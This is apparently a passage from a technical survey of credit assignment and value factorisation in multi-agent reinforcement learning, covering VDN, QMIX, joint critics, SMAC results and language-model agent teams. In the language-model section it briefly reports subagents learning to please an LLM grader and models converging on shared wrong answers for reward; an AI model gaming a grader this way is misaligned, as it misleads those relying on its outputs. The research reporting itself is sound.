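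Kuba and colleagues (2022) proved a different exact division, the multi-agent advantage decomposition. Put the agents in some order, and let $Q^{1:m}(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ be the team's expected return once the first $m$ agents' actions are known and the rest still follow their policies. The $m$-th agent's credit is

$$A^m = Q^{1:m}(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}).$$

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the team's advantage. The result holds for every team game, joint policy and ordering of the agents. It also supports a training method in which agents update in turn, each accounting for the earlier changes, so that the team's return never falls.

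The credits depend on the order in which the robots are counted. When robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, counting robot 1 first gives credits of −0.5 for robot 1 and 1.682 for robot 2. Robot 1's credit is negative because going is a poor choice against a partner that tosses a coin. Counting robot 2 first gives 0.682 for robot 1 and 0.5 for robot 2. Both pairs add up to 1.182. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.091 for robot 1 and 1.091 for robot 2, which are the Shapley values for a game in which an absent robot tosses its coin.

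Xu and colleagues use the decomposition to filter the training data for their cooperating robot arms, because an arm may have worked perfectly in a failed attempt or fumbled in a successful one. They fix an order of the arms, train one network to estimate all the values $Q^{1:m}$, and let each arm imitate only its own actions with positive credit. For the two coin-tossing robots, with robot 1 first, this rule keeps robot 1's action when it waits and robot 2's action when exactly one robot goes. Robot 1 then learns to wait, robot 2 continues to toss its coin, and the team's value rises from 1.818 to 2.727.

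### Giving each agent its own reward

In a Markov game each agent has its own reward function, which removes part of the credit assignment problem. If each of the 101 agents received its own choice as its reward, instead of the sum of all choices, it would not need a method for finding its share. Teammates can still add noise by affecting an agent's reward or the states it reaches.

The designer of a team has to choose the local rewards, and a bad choice changes the equilibria. Suppose the designer of the door team wants to encourage initiative and rewards each robot only for trying to go, with 1 for each attempt. Always going is now the best response to any stationary policy of the partner. In the only stationary equilibrium, both robots collide forever, so each robot's own return is 10 and the team's return is −20. This is not an equilibrium under the true team reward, because either robot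 could raise the team's return to 3 by waiting. Foerster and colleagues add that hand-made individual rewards often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice for the team.

### Teams of language models

Since 2025, much of the new work on credit has concerned teams of language models, in which a main agent typically splits up a question and subagents search the web or check results. Most of these methods build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several attempts at the same question and credits each with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) cites a software-engineering setup in which one attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With a team, a method must also work out which agent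 wrote the useful tokens, but only 4 of the survey's 56 core methods deal with several agents.

The simplest remedy is a hand-designed mixture of rewards. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) use one in M-GRPO, where a subagent's reward is 10% for correct formatting, 40% for the correctness of the main agent's final answer and 50% for another language model's grade of the subagent's work. They warn that too much weight on the final answer makes the signal noisy, and too much on the grade teaches subagents to please the grader. *MAS-OPD* (2026) objects more generally that local rewards depend on task-specific rules.

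Other methods try to measure or judge each contribution:

- **SHARP**, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), masks one subagent's work and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The change is that subagent's credit, which comes on top of the shared reward and a reward for valid tool calls. The main agent gets a credit based on the average positive credit of its subagents. The method takes its name from the Shapley value but computes only the last step of it, the loss from removing one agent from the full team.
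- **LEAD-RL**, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, keeps the team's result as the only reward. A language model that knows the right answer labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports never receive negative credit, harmful ones never receive positive credit, and neutral ones receive the team's.
- **OPSD4MAS**, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, assigns credit to single tokens. An outside model extracts facts from the next few messages, for example that 2123 is $11 \times 193$ and not $13 \times 163$. A token gets positive credit if the agent would have been more likely to write it had it known those facts, and this credit supplements GRPO's.
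- **LangMARL**, by Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, leaves the models' weights alone. Each agent's policy is a text of instructions. A critic model reads the whole episode and writes down how each agent helped or hurt, and another model revises the instructions.

When a team trained with a credit assignment method outperforms a single agent or an untrained team, the gain could come from many parts of the system. Comparing it with the same team trained on a plain shared reward tests the credit assignment method itself.

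| Method | Test | Plain shared reward | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-GRPO | none with a shared reward | – | – |
| SHARP | MuSiQue, multi-step questions | 47.00% | 50.76% |
| LEAD-RL | BrowseComp, hard web searches | 71.00% | 73.49% |
| OPSD4MAS | six sets of maths problems, mean | 55.45% | 64.33% |
| LangMARL | two cooperative games | curves only | curves only |

Hong and colleagues compare M-GRPO with a single agent and with a team whose subagent stays frozen. M-GRPO outperforms both, which shows that training both roles helps, but doesn't show that the 40/50 split helps.

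For SHARP, crediting only the main agent raised the score to 47.60%, and crediting only the subagents raised it to 48.00%. Achieving the full gain required crediting both. Across four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, against 30.81 for MATPO, the best competing method, which gives all agents the same reward. The abstract reports a 14% gain over multi-agent baselines because it includes weaker methods in the average. After training, masking changed the result for only about 17% of subagents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* interprets this as a sign that many calls are redundant, but masking also gives zero credit to two subagents that both found the answer.

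Wu and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, using the same starting checkpoint, data and validation set for each variant. The checkpoint scored 72.50%, so reinforcement learning with shared credit lowered the team's score, and LEAD-RL raised it by only one point. The gain in speed was larger. When parallel searches count as one step, LEAD-RL needed 244 steps per question, compared with 323 for shared credit and 403 for the checkpoint. LEAD-RL also produced more reports labelled helpful, but this is weak evidence because the labels come from the kind of judge used in training.

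The shared-reward baseline for OPSD4MAS normalises the team's result separately for each agent, which makes it slightly stronger than the plain version. The average gain of 8.87 points weights all six problem sets equally. The three smallest sets, contests with 143 problems in total, gained 14 to 18 points, while the 500 problems of MATH-500 gained 0.55. Weighting every problem equally reduces the average gain to about 3.7 points. Wang and colleagues also show that extra credit can lower scores. On the three contests, the shared reward scored 49.63%. Using the raw later messages as the source of token credit lowered this to 33.24%, and using extracted but unfiltered facts lowered it to 42.57%. Only facts that passed a test against the agent's own outcome credit helped, raising the score to 64.91%.

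A coarse credit signal can also work better at first. *MoRSE* (2026) assigns credit within groups of attempts that follow the same route through a team. Ordinary GRPO over the merged attempts outperformed this method early in training, but then became unstable and fell behind.

Yao and colleagues report a clear drop in performance when they train all agents on the shared reward instead of individual credits. Their results on Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball and each piston sees only a small part of the scene, are more informative. TextGrad, the strongest competing method, writes one piece of feedback for the whole team. LangMARL's lead over it grew from 3.7 points with 10 pistons to 5.3 with 12, 7.1 with 16 and 8.6 with 20. This growth is consistent with the noise calculation, although the two methods differ in more than how they assign credit.

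## Joint critics and factored value functions

Methods for centralised training with decentralised execution use the agents' joint information in two main ways. A joint critic estimates the team's value from all of this information, and the algorithm uses the estimate to adjust each agent's policy. A factored value function builds the team's $Q$ from one function per agent, and each agent later acts by maximising its own function.

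### What a joint critic estimates

A simple joint critic learns a value $V(h)$, where $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ contains every agent's history. After each step, the algorithm computes the TD error $\delta_t$ using $V(h)$ in place of $V(s)$, and each agent $i$ updates its policy in the direction $\delta_t \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) stresses that the critic estimates the value of the agents' current separate policies, not of a controller that could act on all the agents' information.

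The difference matters in the penalty game from the section on cooperation, where a perfect joint critic values (A, A) at 10 but agent 1 can change only its own probability of choosing A. So while its partner chooses at random, the critic's values for A average −3.33, the same average that misled the independent learners.

In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in general that, if the critics are accurate, each agent's expected update is the same with a joint critic as with separate critics based on each agent's own history. In their experiments on Claus and Boutilier's second game, where the best outcome is worth 11, learners with either kind of critic settled on the outcome worth 5, while a central controller always found the best outcome.

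A clear advantage of joint critics over factored value functions is that they don't need a shared reward. MADDPG, a 2017 method for continuous actions, trains a separate joint critic for each agent, so it also works when the agents' interests differ.

### Do joint critics reduce noise?

Lyu and colleagues prove that, when critics are accurate, policy updates have at least as much variance with a joint critic as with separate critics. Researchers had often justified joint critics by saying that they make learning less noisy.

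"Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of two agents making breakfast together, where agent 1 chooses the food and agent 2 the drink. Cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka 1, and the other combinations 0. If agent 2 chooses milk or vodka with equal probability, a separate critic for agent 1 always values cereal at 1.5, while a joint critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink. Both average 1.5, but the joint critic adds variance to agent 1's update because its value changes with agent 2's random choice.

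A critic that takes only the true state as input can also be biased. Suppose a rescuer can listen for the victim before choosing a door. Listening doesn't move the victim, so the state stays the same, and the critic gives the same value to a rescuer that has listened and one that hasn't. That value is too low for the first and too high for the second. Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that takes both the state and the histories, which removes the bias but can add still more variance.

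These proofs assume that the critics have finished learning, but a separate critic is harder to train because it has to average over teammates whose policies keep changing, whereas the joint value of cereal with milk stays at 3. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore describes the choice as a trade-off between bias in the critic and variance in the policy updates, without claiming that either kind is always better. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference on most of the benchmarks they tried. They also note that agents can observe so much in popular benchmarks that a state-only critic's bias rarely shows.

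Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, study an agent whose limited memory merges situations that it should distinguish. They bound the learning error and show that adding the state to the critic's inputs removes the terms in the bound caused by this merging. The proof covers a single agent and linear value functions, so it supports using extra information in training but does not settle the question for multiple agents.

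*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an algorithm can average a joint critic's values over the actions the other agents might have taken. In the breakfast example, this averages 3 and 0 back to 1.5 and removes the noise from agent 2's coin. The number of action combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten robots that have five actions each, an exact average for one robot covers $5^9$, or about 2 million, combinations of the other robots' actions.

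McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They train some members of a team to work with teammates whose policies are fixed but unknown. Lyu and colleagues compared updates that use the critic's value directly, whereas McAlinden and colleagues subtract it as a baseline from an estimate of the return. That estimate already contains noise from the teammates, and a good baseline can cancel part of that noise.

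With the same return estimate and an exact critic, adding the teammates' histories to the baseline reduces the variance for a given action when

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the action's value and of the baseline across the teammates' possible histories, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the value and the baseline. The baseline helps if teammates who are good for the policy as a whole are also good for this action.

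In one example, six agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all of them match. Two agents are learning. The other four either mostly choose 0 or mostly choose 1, with equal probability. If the learners both choose 0 with probability 0.8 and otherwise both choose 1, the joint critic lowers the variance for choosing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. If they both choose 0 with probability 0.2, it raises the variance to about 0.265.

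McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the helpful cases dominate, because a policy mostly takes actions that resemble its average behaviour. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it. In a hunting game, the joint critic raised returns with all four types of teammate, and the gain was statistically significant for three. In a StarCraft battle of eight units against nine, it significantly improved one of their two algorithms with all five types of teammate, but didn't significantly improve the other with any of them.

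### When a team value can be split safely

A factored value function gives agent $i$ a utility $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and the agent picks the action with the highest utility. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the condition that makes this safe Individual-Global-Max:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q(h, a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big).$$

The condition means that the agents' individual best actions must together form the best joint action. The utilities need not predict any return. The condition also reduces the computation needed for training. Q-learning needs the maximum of $Q$ at every update, and the agents can find it by maximising their utilities separately, without checking every joint action.

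If every agent sees the state, there are always individual utilities that let the agents choose an optimal joint action by each maximizing its own. Each agent can give 1 to its part of the same optimal joint action and 0 to its other actions. For the team of robots at the door, this also settles which one goes first.

With private observations there may be no suitable utilities. Suppose the two rescuers score $p = -2$ for entering different doors. When their signals agree, the best joint action is for both to follow them, so each rescuer's utilities must favour the door its own signal points to. But when the signals disagree, the rescuers then split up and earn −2, although entering the same door would earn 0 on average.

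### VDN: adding the utilities

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use the simplest split, a sum:

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

VDN represents the team's value as a sum of one term per agent, so the agents maximize the sum when each maximizes its own term. No agent receives its own reward. The algorithm compares the sum with the team's reward plus the discounted value of the next step, and backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent's network.

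Sunehag and colleagues designed value-decomposition networks (VDN) to avoid "lazy" agents. For example, if one player on a two-player soccer team scores more often, the other's shots lower the team's average result, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. In their tests on two-player mazes, a central learner with one value for each joint action had this problem. VDN did much better than both the central learner and independent learners.

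### VDN on the penalty game

Suppose both agents in the penalty game choose at random, and VDN fits the payoffs with the smallest squared error. The best fit gives each agent a utility of −2.22 for A, −3.56 for B and 2.44 for C. These are the predicted team payoffs, with the true ones in brackets:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | −4.44 (10) | −5.78 (−20) | 0.22 (0) |
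| **Agent 1: B** | −5.78 (−20) | −7.11 (6) | −1.11 (0) |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0.22 (0) | −1.11 (0) | 4.89 (4) |

Both agents choose C and earn 4. More data from random play would not help, because no sum of two utilities can closely fit this table. This is relative overgeneralisation again, despite centralised training.

In a game with several steps, the errors can also compound, because each new target includes the maximum of the current fit. With data from random play in the team version of the door game, VDN converges to a value of 3.64 if both robots wait, 2.64 if one goes and 1.64 if both go. Both robots therefore wait forever and earn 0, although the most that any policy can earn is 3.

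### QMIX: a monotone mixing network

*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a neural network $f_s$ that depends on the state:

$$Q = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

The team's value cannot fall when an agent's utility rises, so it cannot fall as the agents switch one by one to their highest-utility actions. The condition therefore holds.

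The network is monotone in the utilities because its weights can't be negative. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute those weights from the state and take their absolute values. The monotonicity constraint therefore applies only to the utilities, and the state can affect the team's value in any way.

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of past episodes from a replay buffer, a store of recorded experience.
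2. Compute each agent's utility for the action it took, and mix the utilities into $Q$.
3. Find each agent's highest utility at the next step and mix those. This step uses an older copy of the networks, so that the targets don't shift with every update.
4. Form the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$, using the result of step 3 as the maximum.
5. Reduce $(y - Q)^2$ by changing the mixing, hypernetwork and agent parameters together.

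*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows QMIX's advantage over VDN on a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. The first gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. The second gives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN estimated the reward of 8 at only 6.51, so its agent 1 chose the first table. QMIX learned the value of 8 exactly.

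The second table is monotone, because B is at least as good as A whatever the partner does. Garrido-Merchán's test for non-monotone tables is to check whether an agent's ranking of two actions ever reverses, and in the penalty game it does. When agent 2 plays A, agent 1 gets 10 from A and −20 from B. When agent 2 plays B, agent 1 gets −20 from A and 6 from B. A monotone mixer has to rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it can't represent the game.

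QMIX also leads the agents to choose the wrong action, C. Among all monotone tables, the one with the smallest squared error under random play gives 4 for (C, C) and 3.33 for (A, A). QMIX still comes much closer than VDN to valuing A correctly.

### QTRAN, QPLEX and weighted QMIX

The penalty game satisfies the Individual-Global-Max condition, so the failure comes from the sum and the monotone mixer, which impose stricter constraints than necessary. Three later methods relax these constraints in different ways.

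**QTRAN** learns an unrestricted joint value as well as the utilities. When the agents see the state, the sum of the utilities only has to equal the joint value at the agents' own best actions and be at least as large everywhere else. In the penalty game, utilities of 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C meet both requirements. They sum to 10 for (A, A), 6 for (B, B) and 4 for (C, C), and their sums exceed the true payoff for every other pair of actions. Both agents therefore choose A. When observations are private, a third network adds a correction.

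**QPLEX**, from 2021, writes the team's value as

$$Q(h,a) = V(h) + \sum_i \lambda_i(h,a)\, A_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0,$$

where $A_i$ is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for the others. The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole joint action without changing which action is best. For the penalty game, set $V = 10$ and give B and C an $A_i$ of −1. A weight of 30 then turns (A, B) into −20, and two weights of 3 turn (C, C) into 4.

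*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotone mixer but gives more weight in the fit to joint actions that look good. It also learns an unrestricted joint value to help identify them. Suppose every other joint action counts for a hundredth as much as (A, A). The closest monotone table then gives the correct value of 10 for (A, A) and only 1.33 for (C, C), so the team chooses A. The values of the other joint actions remain wrong.

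*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) finds that Q-learning can diverge without bound when the joint value is a sum of per-agent values. With the wider class, which includes every value function satisfying the condition, it converges to the global optimum in an idealised set of problems.

QTRAN is harder to train, though. Solving its constraints exactly would involve every joint action, so it adds penalties for violations instead. In StarCraft tests by QMIX's developers, QTRAN learned far more slowly than VDN and QMIX on one easy map and did poorly on another.

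### The StarCraft results

The usual test for these methods is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is near it, and fights an army run by the game's built-in rules.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that QMIX had the highest average win rate across the 14 SMAC maps. QMIX won over 95% of its battles on all five easy maps, but made real progress on only two of the five hardest. Independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX beat COMA by a wide margin. On one map with 24 units a side, independent Q-learning won easily while the other methods struggled.

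These results are weaker evidence about non-additive games than they seem. The trained mixing networks were almost linear on the maps that QMIX's developers examined, and a mixer with two purely linear layers did nearly as well as the full one. QMIX's lead over VDN came mainly from its use of the state and a network architecture that was easier to train.

Joint critics later became competitive. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO, in which each agent has its own critic, matched or beat joint methods such as QMIX on SMAC with little tuning. In 2021, Yu and colleagues reported similarly strong results on SMAC and three other benchmarks for MAPPO, which is PPO with a joint critic. COMA's poor results therefore do not show that joint critics perform poorly in general. The success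 of independent PPO also suggests that good tuning mattered more than joint information on the SMAC maps.

### SMACv2 and later comparisons

SMAC was a flawed test because its battles began in nearly the same way each time. The developers of its successor, SMACv2, showed that a policy given only the time step could win a fair share of battles on many maps. SMACv2 randomises the starting positions and unit types. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) describes the aim of this change as rewarding adaptive coordination over fixed strategies.

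In *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025), the factored methods VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX, which date from 2017 to 2021, all did notably worse than newer methods on three of the new maps with ten units a side. QTRAN and QPLEX can represent more games than QMIX, but they still did worse than the newer methods.

In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the credit assignment method MACA outperformed every method it was compared with on SMACv2. PPO-Mix, which combines PPO with a mixing network, generally did well on SMACv2 but failed on some of the older SMAC maps, so good results on one benchmark don't guarantee good results on the other.

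Independent PPO has also looked weaker when rewards are rare. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) compared it with MAPPO and a goal-reaching method on SMACv2 with sparse rewards. MAPPO was the best on average with five agents, and the goal-reaching method won more often with ten. The paper is inconsistent about independent PPO's win rate, which is effectively zero in a figure caption but non-trivial in the text. In *TABX*, by contrast, independent PPO came out ahead.

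These rankings are only rough evidence, because the developers of a new method usually test the older ones themselves, often with few training runs. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025), which puts a monotone mixer inside a joint critic, repeats each experiment only three times.

Recent papers still compare against the older methods or build on them. *Coordination Matters* (2026) includes VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, independent Q-learning and MAPPO in its comparison, and *SACHI* (2026) extends QMIX by letting agents exchange information before they compute their utilities.

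## One agent or several: borderline cases

Engineers can often model the same system with one agent or several. For example, either a single controller or a hundred agents could run the power plant. The answers to four questions usually determine which model fits.

| Question | Points to one agent | Points to several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses actions separately? | One rule picks all the actions together | Each agent picks its own action without knowing the others' |
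| Whose rewards differ? | Only one return counts | The agents have different returns |
| Who adapts? | Everything outside the agent follows fixed rules | Other agents change their policies |
| Who sees what? | Whoever chooses has all the information | Agents hold private information |

If a single policy chooses every action, the model is an MDP, however many machines carry out the actions. If several agents choose but only one adapts, that agent faces an induced MDP, in which the other agents' fixed policies are part of the environment. Agents that adapt together and share one reward and all observations can find their best return by solving an MDP over joint actions, but they still need a convention for choosing among joint actions when several are optimal. Private observations turn the team's problem into a Dec-POMDP, and different rewards turn it into a game with mixed or opposed interests.

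Garrido-Merchán offers a useful check on the claim that a game is an MDP. The claim can hold by definition, when the two models have the same parts under different names, or by theorem, when some map between them preserves values and solutions. Or the models may only look alike, as when an agent treats learning opponents as part of the environment.

### An MDP with uncertain transition probabilities

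Suppose the single robot knows only that the shutter blocks the doorway between a quarter and half of the time. A robust MDP replaces the transition function with a set of possible ones, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst case. Researchers usually analyze this problem by imagining an opponent, "nature", that picks the worst transition function in the set.

Let $\mathcal{P}_s$ be the set of transition probabilities that nature can choose in state $s$, and let the reward $r(s,a,s')$ depend on the next state. The operator is

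$$(ZV)(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_s} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

In the door example, nature chooses the highest blocking rate it is allowed. Always going is then worth 0.909, compared with 1.613 at the lowest rate, and is still the best policy. If the shutter could block as often as three steps in four, the robot should wait.

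This is Shapley's operator with nature as the opponent, so it is a contraction with a unique fixed point. The robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum Markov game if each $\mathcal{P}_s$ is closed and convex and nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others, a condition called rectangularity. When linear inequalities define $\mathcal{P}_s$, the set has finitely many corners, which are nature's actions in the game. Nature can reach every other point of the set by mixing these actions.

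Without rectangularity, the operator can be too pessimistic. Suppose the robot must pass two doors in a row, a bump only delays it, and passing the last door gives a reward of 2. An engineer knows that one door's shutter is faulty and blocks the robot half the time, but not which one. The route is worth 1.636 wherever the fault is. The operator minimises at each door separately, so it computes the value as if both shutters were faulty and returns 1.488.

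Whether the robot should randomise depends on what nature sees. Suppose the robot faces a left and a right doorway, which nature can block with probabilities that add up to at most 1. A robot that always goes left bumps forever, so the best deterministic policy is to wait, which gets 0. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose a doorway bumps at most half the time and gets 0.909. Badger and colleagues study sets of probabilities like this one, where all the actions in a state share one error budget.

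If nature sees the action before it sets the probabilities, it can block whichever doorway the robot has picked. Each action's worst-case value then doesn't depend on how often the robot chooses it, so some deterministic policy is optimal, as in a turn-based zero-sum game. The same holds if each action has a separate set of possible probabilities, even when nature moves first.

The designer gives the shutter a reward opposed to the robot's to build caution into the model, not because the shutter has goals. This makes sense only when the designer's concern is the worst case.

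### One network that plays every agent

There is one agent if a single output specifies the whole joint action, and there are several if each agent's action is drawn separately, based on that agent's own input. Self-play and weight sharing therefore involve several agents, even though one neural network supplies all their policies.

In the team version of the door game, the best return depends on how a single network chooses the robots' actions.

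| How the network acts | Separate choices per step | Best team return |
|---|---|---|
| One output picks both robots' actions | 1 | 3 |
| Each robot runs a copy with identical input | 2 | 2.286 |
| Each robot runs a copy that also receives its serial number | 2 | 3 |

Two robots running identical copies of a network can't agree on who goes first. If the network also receives each robot's serial number as an input, it can learn a convention, although the robots still choose separately.

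Sharing weights also doesn't give the robots a shared interest. In the original door game, the robot that goes first gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose one network is trained for both robots, without serial numbers. If each robot's actions get credit only for that robot's own return, the probability that a robot goes rises to one half under gradient ascent, and each robot gets 0.909. If every action gets credit for the sum of both returns, the probability settles at 0.243 and each robot gets 1.143.

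*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of language models that share weights. Each agent keeps its own history, sees things its teammates can't see and works in its own copy of the task. The agents learn about one another only through messages they choose to send and read, so the paper models the team as a Dec-POMDP. Agents get new random names in every episode, which prevents conventions tied to a particular name, though a rule such as "the lowest number goes first" would still be possible.

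A network can also play some of the agents while the rest are treated as part of the environment. ModelScope, a platform for open AI models, describes training on the nine-player party game Werewolves, in which the 7-billion-parameter model being trained plays four of the players and a larger, fixed model plays the other five. Those five are agents in the game but part of the environment for training. The four players controlled by the model being trained still choose their actions separately.

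### A language model with subagents

When a language model hands part of a task to a subagent, the simplest description still has one agent. Calling the subagent is an action, like running a search, and the subagent's report is the next observation. This description is exact if the subagent's weights stay fixed and it starts every call with an empty memory, because the distribution of its reports then depends only on what the main agent sends it. A subagent that keeps its memory between calls also fits this description if the state includes that memory.

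Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. Training can also fit the view of such a system as one agent. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach its model Kimi K2.5 to split tasks among parallel subagents.

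For a lead agent that can start subagents, delegation is just another action, and it may not be worth the cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared such teams with single agents on a coding benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort each. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from the single agents' in only one of the four comparisons.

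A system must be treated as a team when several agents learn, or when each holds information the others lack. Both were true in an experiment that the AI platform Hugging Face published on 26 November 2026. Four agents shared Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. Each received a private whole number from 1 to 99, and one of them had to submit all four numbers in order. The team earned a shared reward for a correct list, minus a penalty for the tokens it generated.

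Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) puts the cost of its example at roughly $50, for about five hours on two H200 processors. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), 75 training updates raised the success rate from 6.56% to 82.34% and cut the tokens per attempt by 37.4%. oaoage's *TRL* (2026) reports that the trained team solved 26 of 32 problems it hadn't seen in training. An untrained team that took the best of eight attempts succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, while the trained team used about 8,000 for one attempt.

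No agent could do this task alone, so the experiment can't show whether a team beats a single agent. Nor does the comparison with an untrained team show which part of the training mattered. The task comes from Jha and colleagues, who tested that directly. Their team reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\text{tokens used by the team}}{N L}\Big)\right),$$

where $S$ is 1 if any agent submits the right answer and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of agents and $L$ is each agent's token limit. A successful team that spends half its allowance earns 0.875. A failed team earns 0 whatever it spends, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

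With the team reward, teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. Teams that learned by imitating their own successful attempts reached 35%. Teams whose members were each rewarded only for their own correct list reached 13%, because their agents learned to stay silent. Sending a number uses up tokens and helps only the others, so each agent does better by waiting for the rest to send theirs. The model, the messages and the task were the same as with the team reward, so the change in rewards alone turned a team game into one with mixed interests, much as in the door example.

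In a second task, agents searched a maze of rooms that any of them could have solved alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as the team reward, because messages from others helped each agent earn its own reward. The fair comparison is with $N$ separately trained agents that never communicate. If each succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one does with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so adding agents helps even without teamwork. Communicating teams of six beat six non-communicating agents by about seven percentage points. With four agents, the lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

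Larger teams need more reliable messages when information is private. If each message gets through with probability 0.95, an agent in a team of four hears from all its teammates with probability 0.857, but in a team of sixteen this probability falls to 0.463. Teams trained with four agents did well at larger sizes but struggled at sixteen. Jha and colleagues used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not replicate, but the gap between 93% and 13% is large.

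Communication also helped much larger models that received no further training. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* that teams sharing notes through a common folder performed as well as four times as many independent agents on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. They add that independent agents can do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure.

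### Models that reward one another

Subagents affect one another through messages, but the two language models in *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) are linked only by the reward. The models have separate weights, and each answers the same question 12 times. An answer earns 1 if it matches the other model's most common answer, and 0 otherwise. The models are not given the correct answer.

When two models are each rewarded for agreeing with the other, each faces a single-agent problem during any one update, because the other's vote is fixed. Over all of training, both models adapt and change each other's rewards, so they are playing a game. Two models that always give the same wrong answer both earn full reward, so shared error is an equilibrium.

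Yang and colleagues work out which answer the two models converge to in training. They assume that each question has one right and one wrong answer, and that both models learn at the same rate in very small steps. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the models' initial probabilities of answering correctly, both models converge to the right answer when $p_A + p_B > 1$ and to the wrong one when $p_A + p_B < 1$.

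A model that trains alone on its own majority vote converges to whichever answer it already favours. If two models start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of answering correctly, training together leads both to the right answer, while the weaker one would end up wrong alone. The theorem also implies that with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, training together leads both to the wrong answer, although the stronger one would end up right alone.

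The method depends on the models making different mistakes. In the experiments, pairs from different model families disagreed more often than pairs from the same family, and across twelve runs, more disagreement went with larger gains. The full method raised four models' average scores on seven benchmarks by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points, which was 0.4 to 1.9 points more than training with correct answers did. The models may therefore have started on the right side of the threshold often enough, though the theorem's simplifications make this hard to check.

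### Opponents that learn from this agent's behaviour

Robot 1 could gain in the long run by teaching robot 2 to wait at the door, but the induced MDP leaves out this benefit. A single-agent problem can capture it only if the state includes robot 2's learning.

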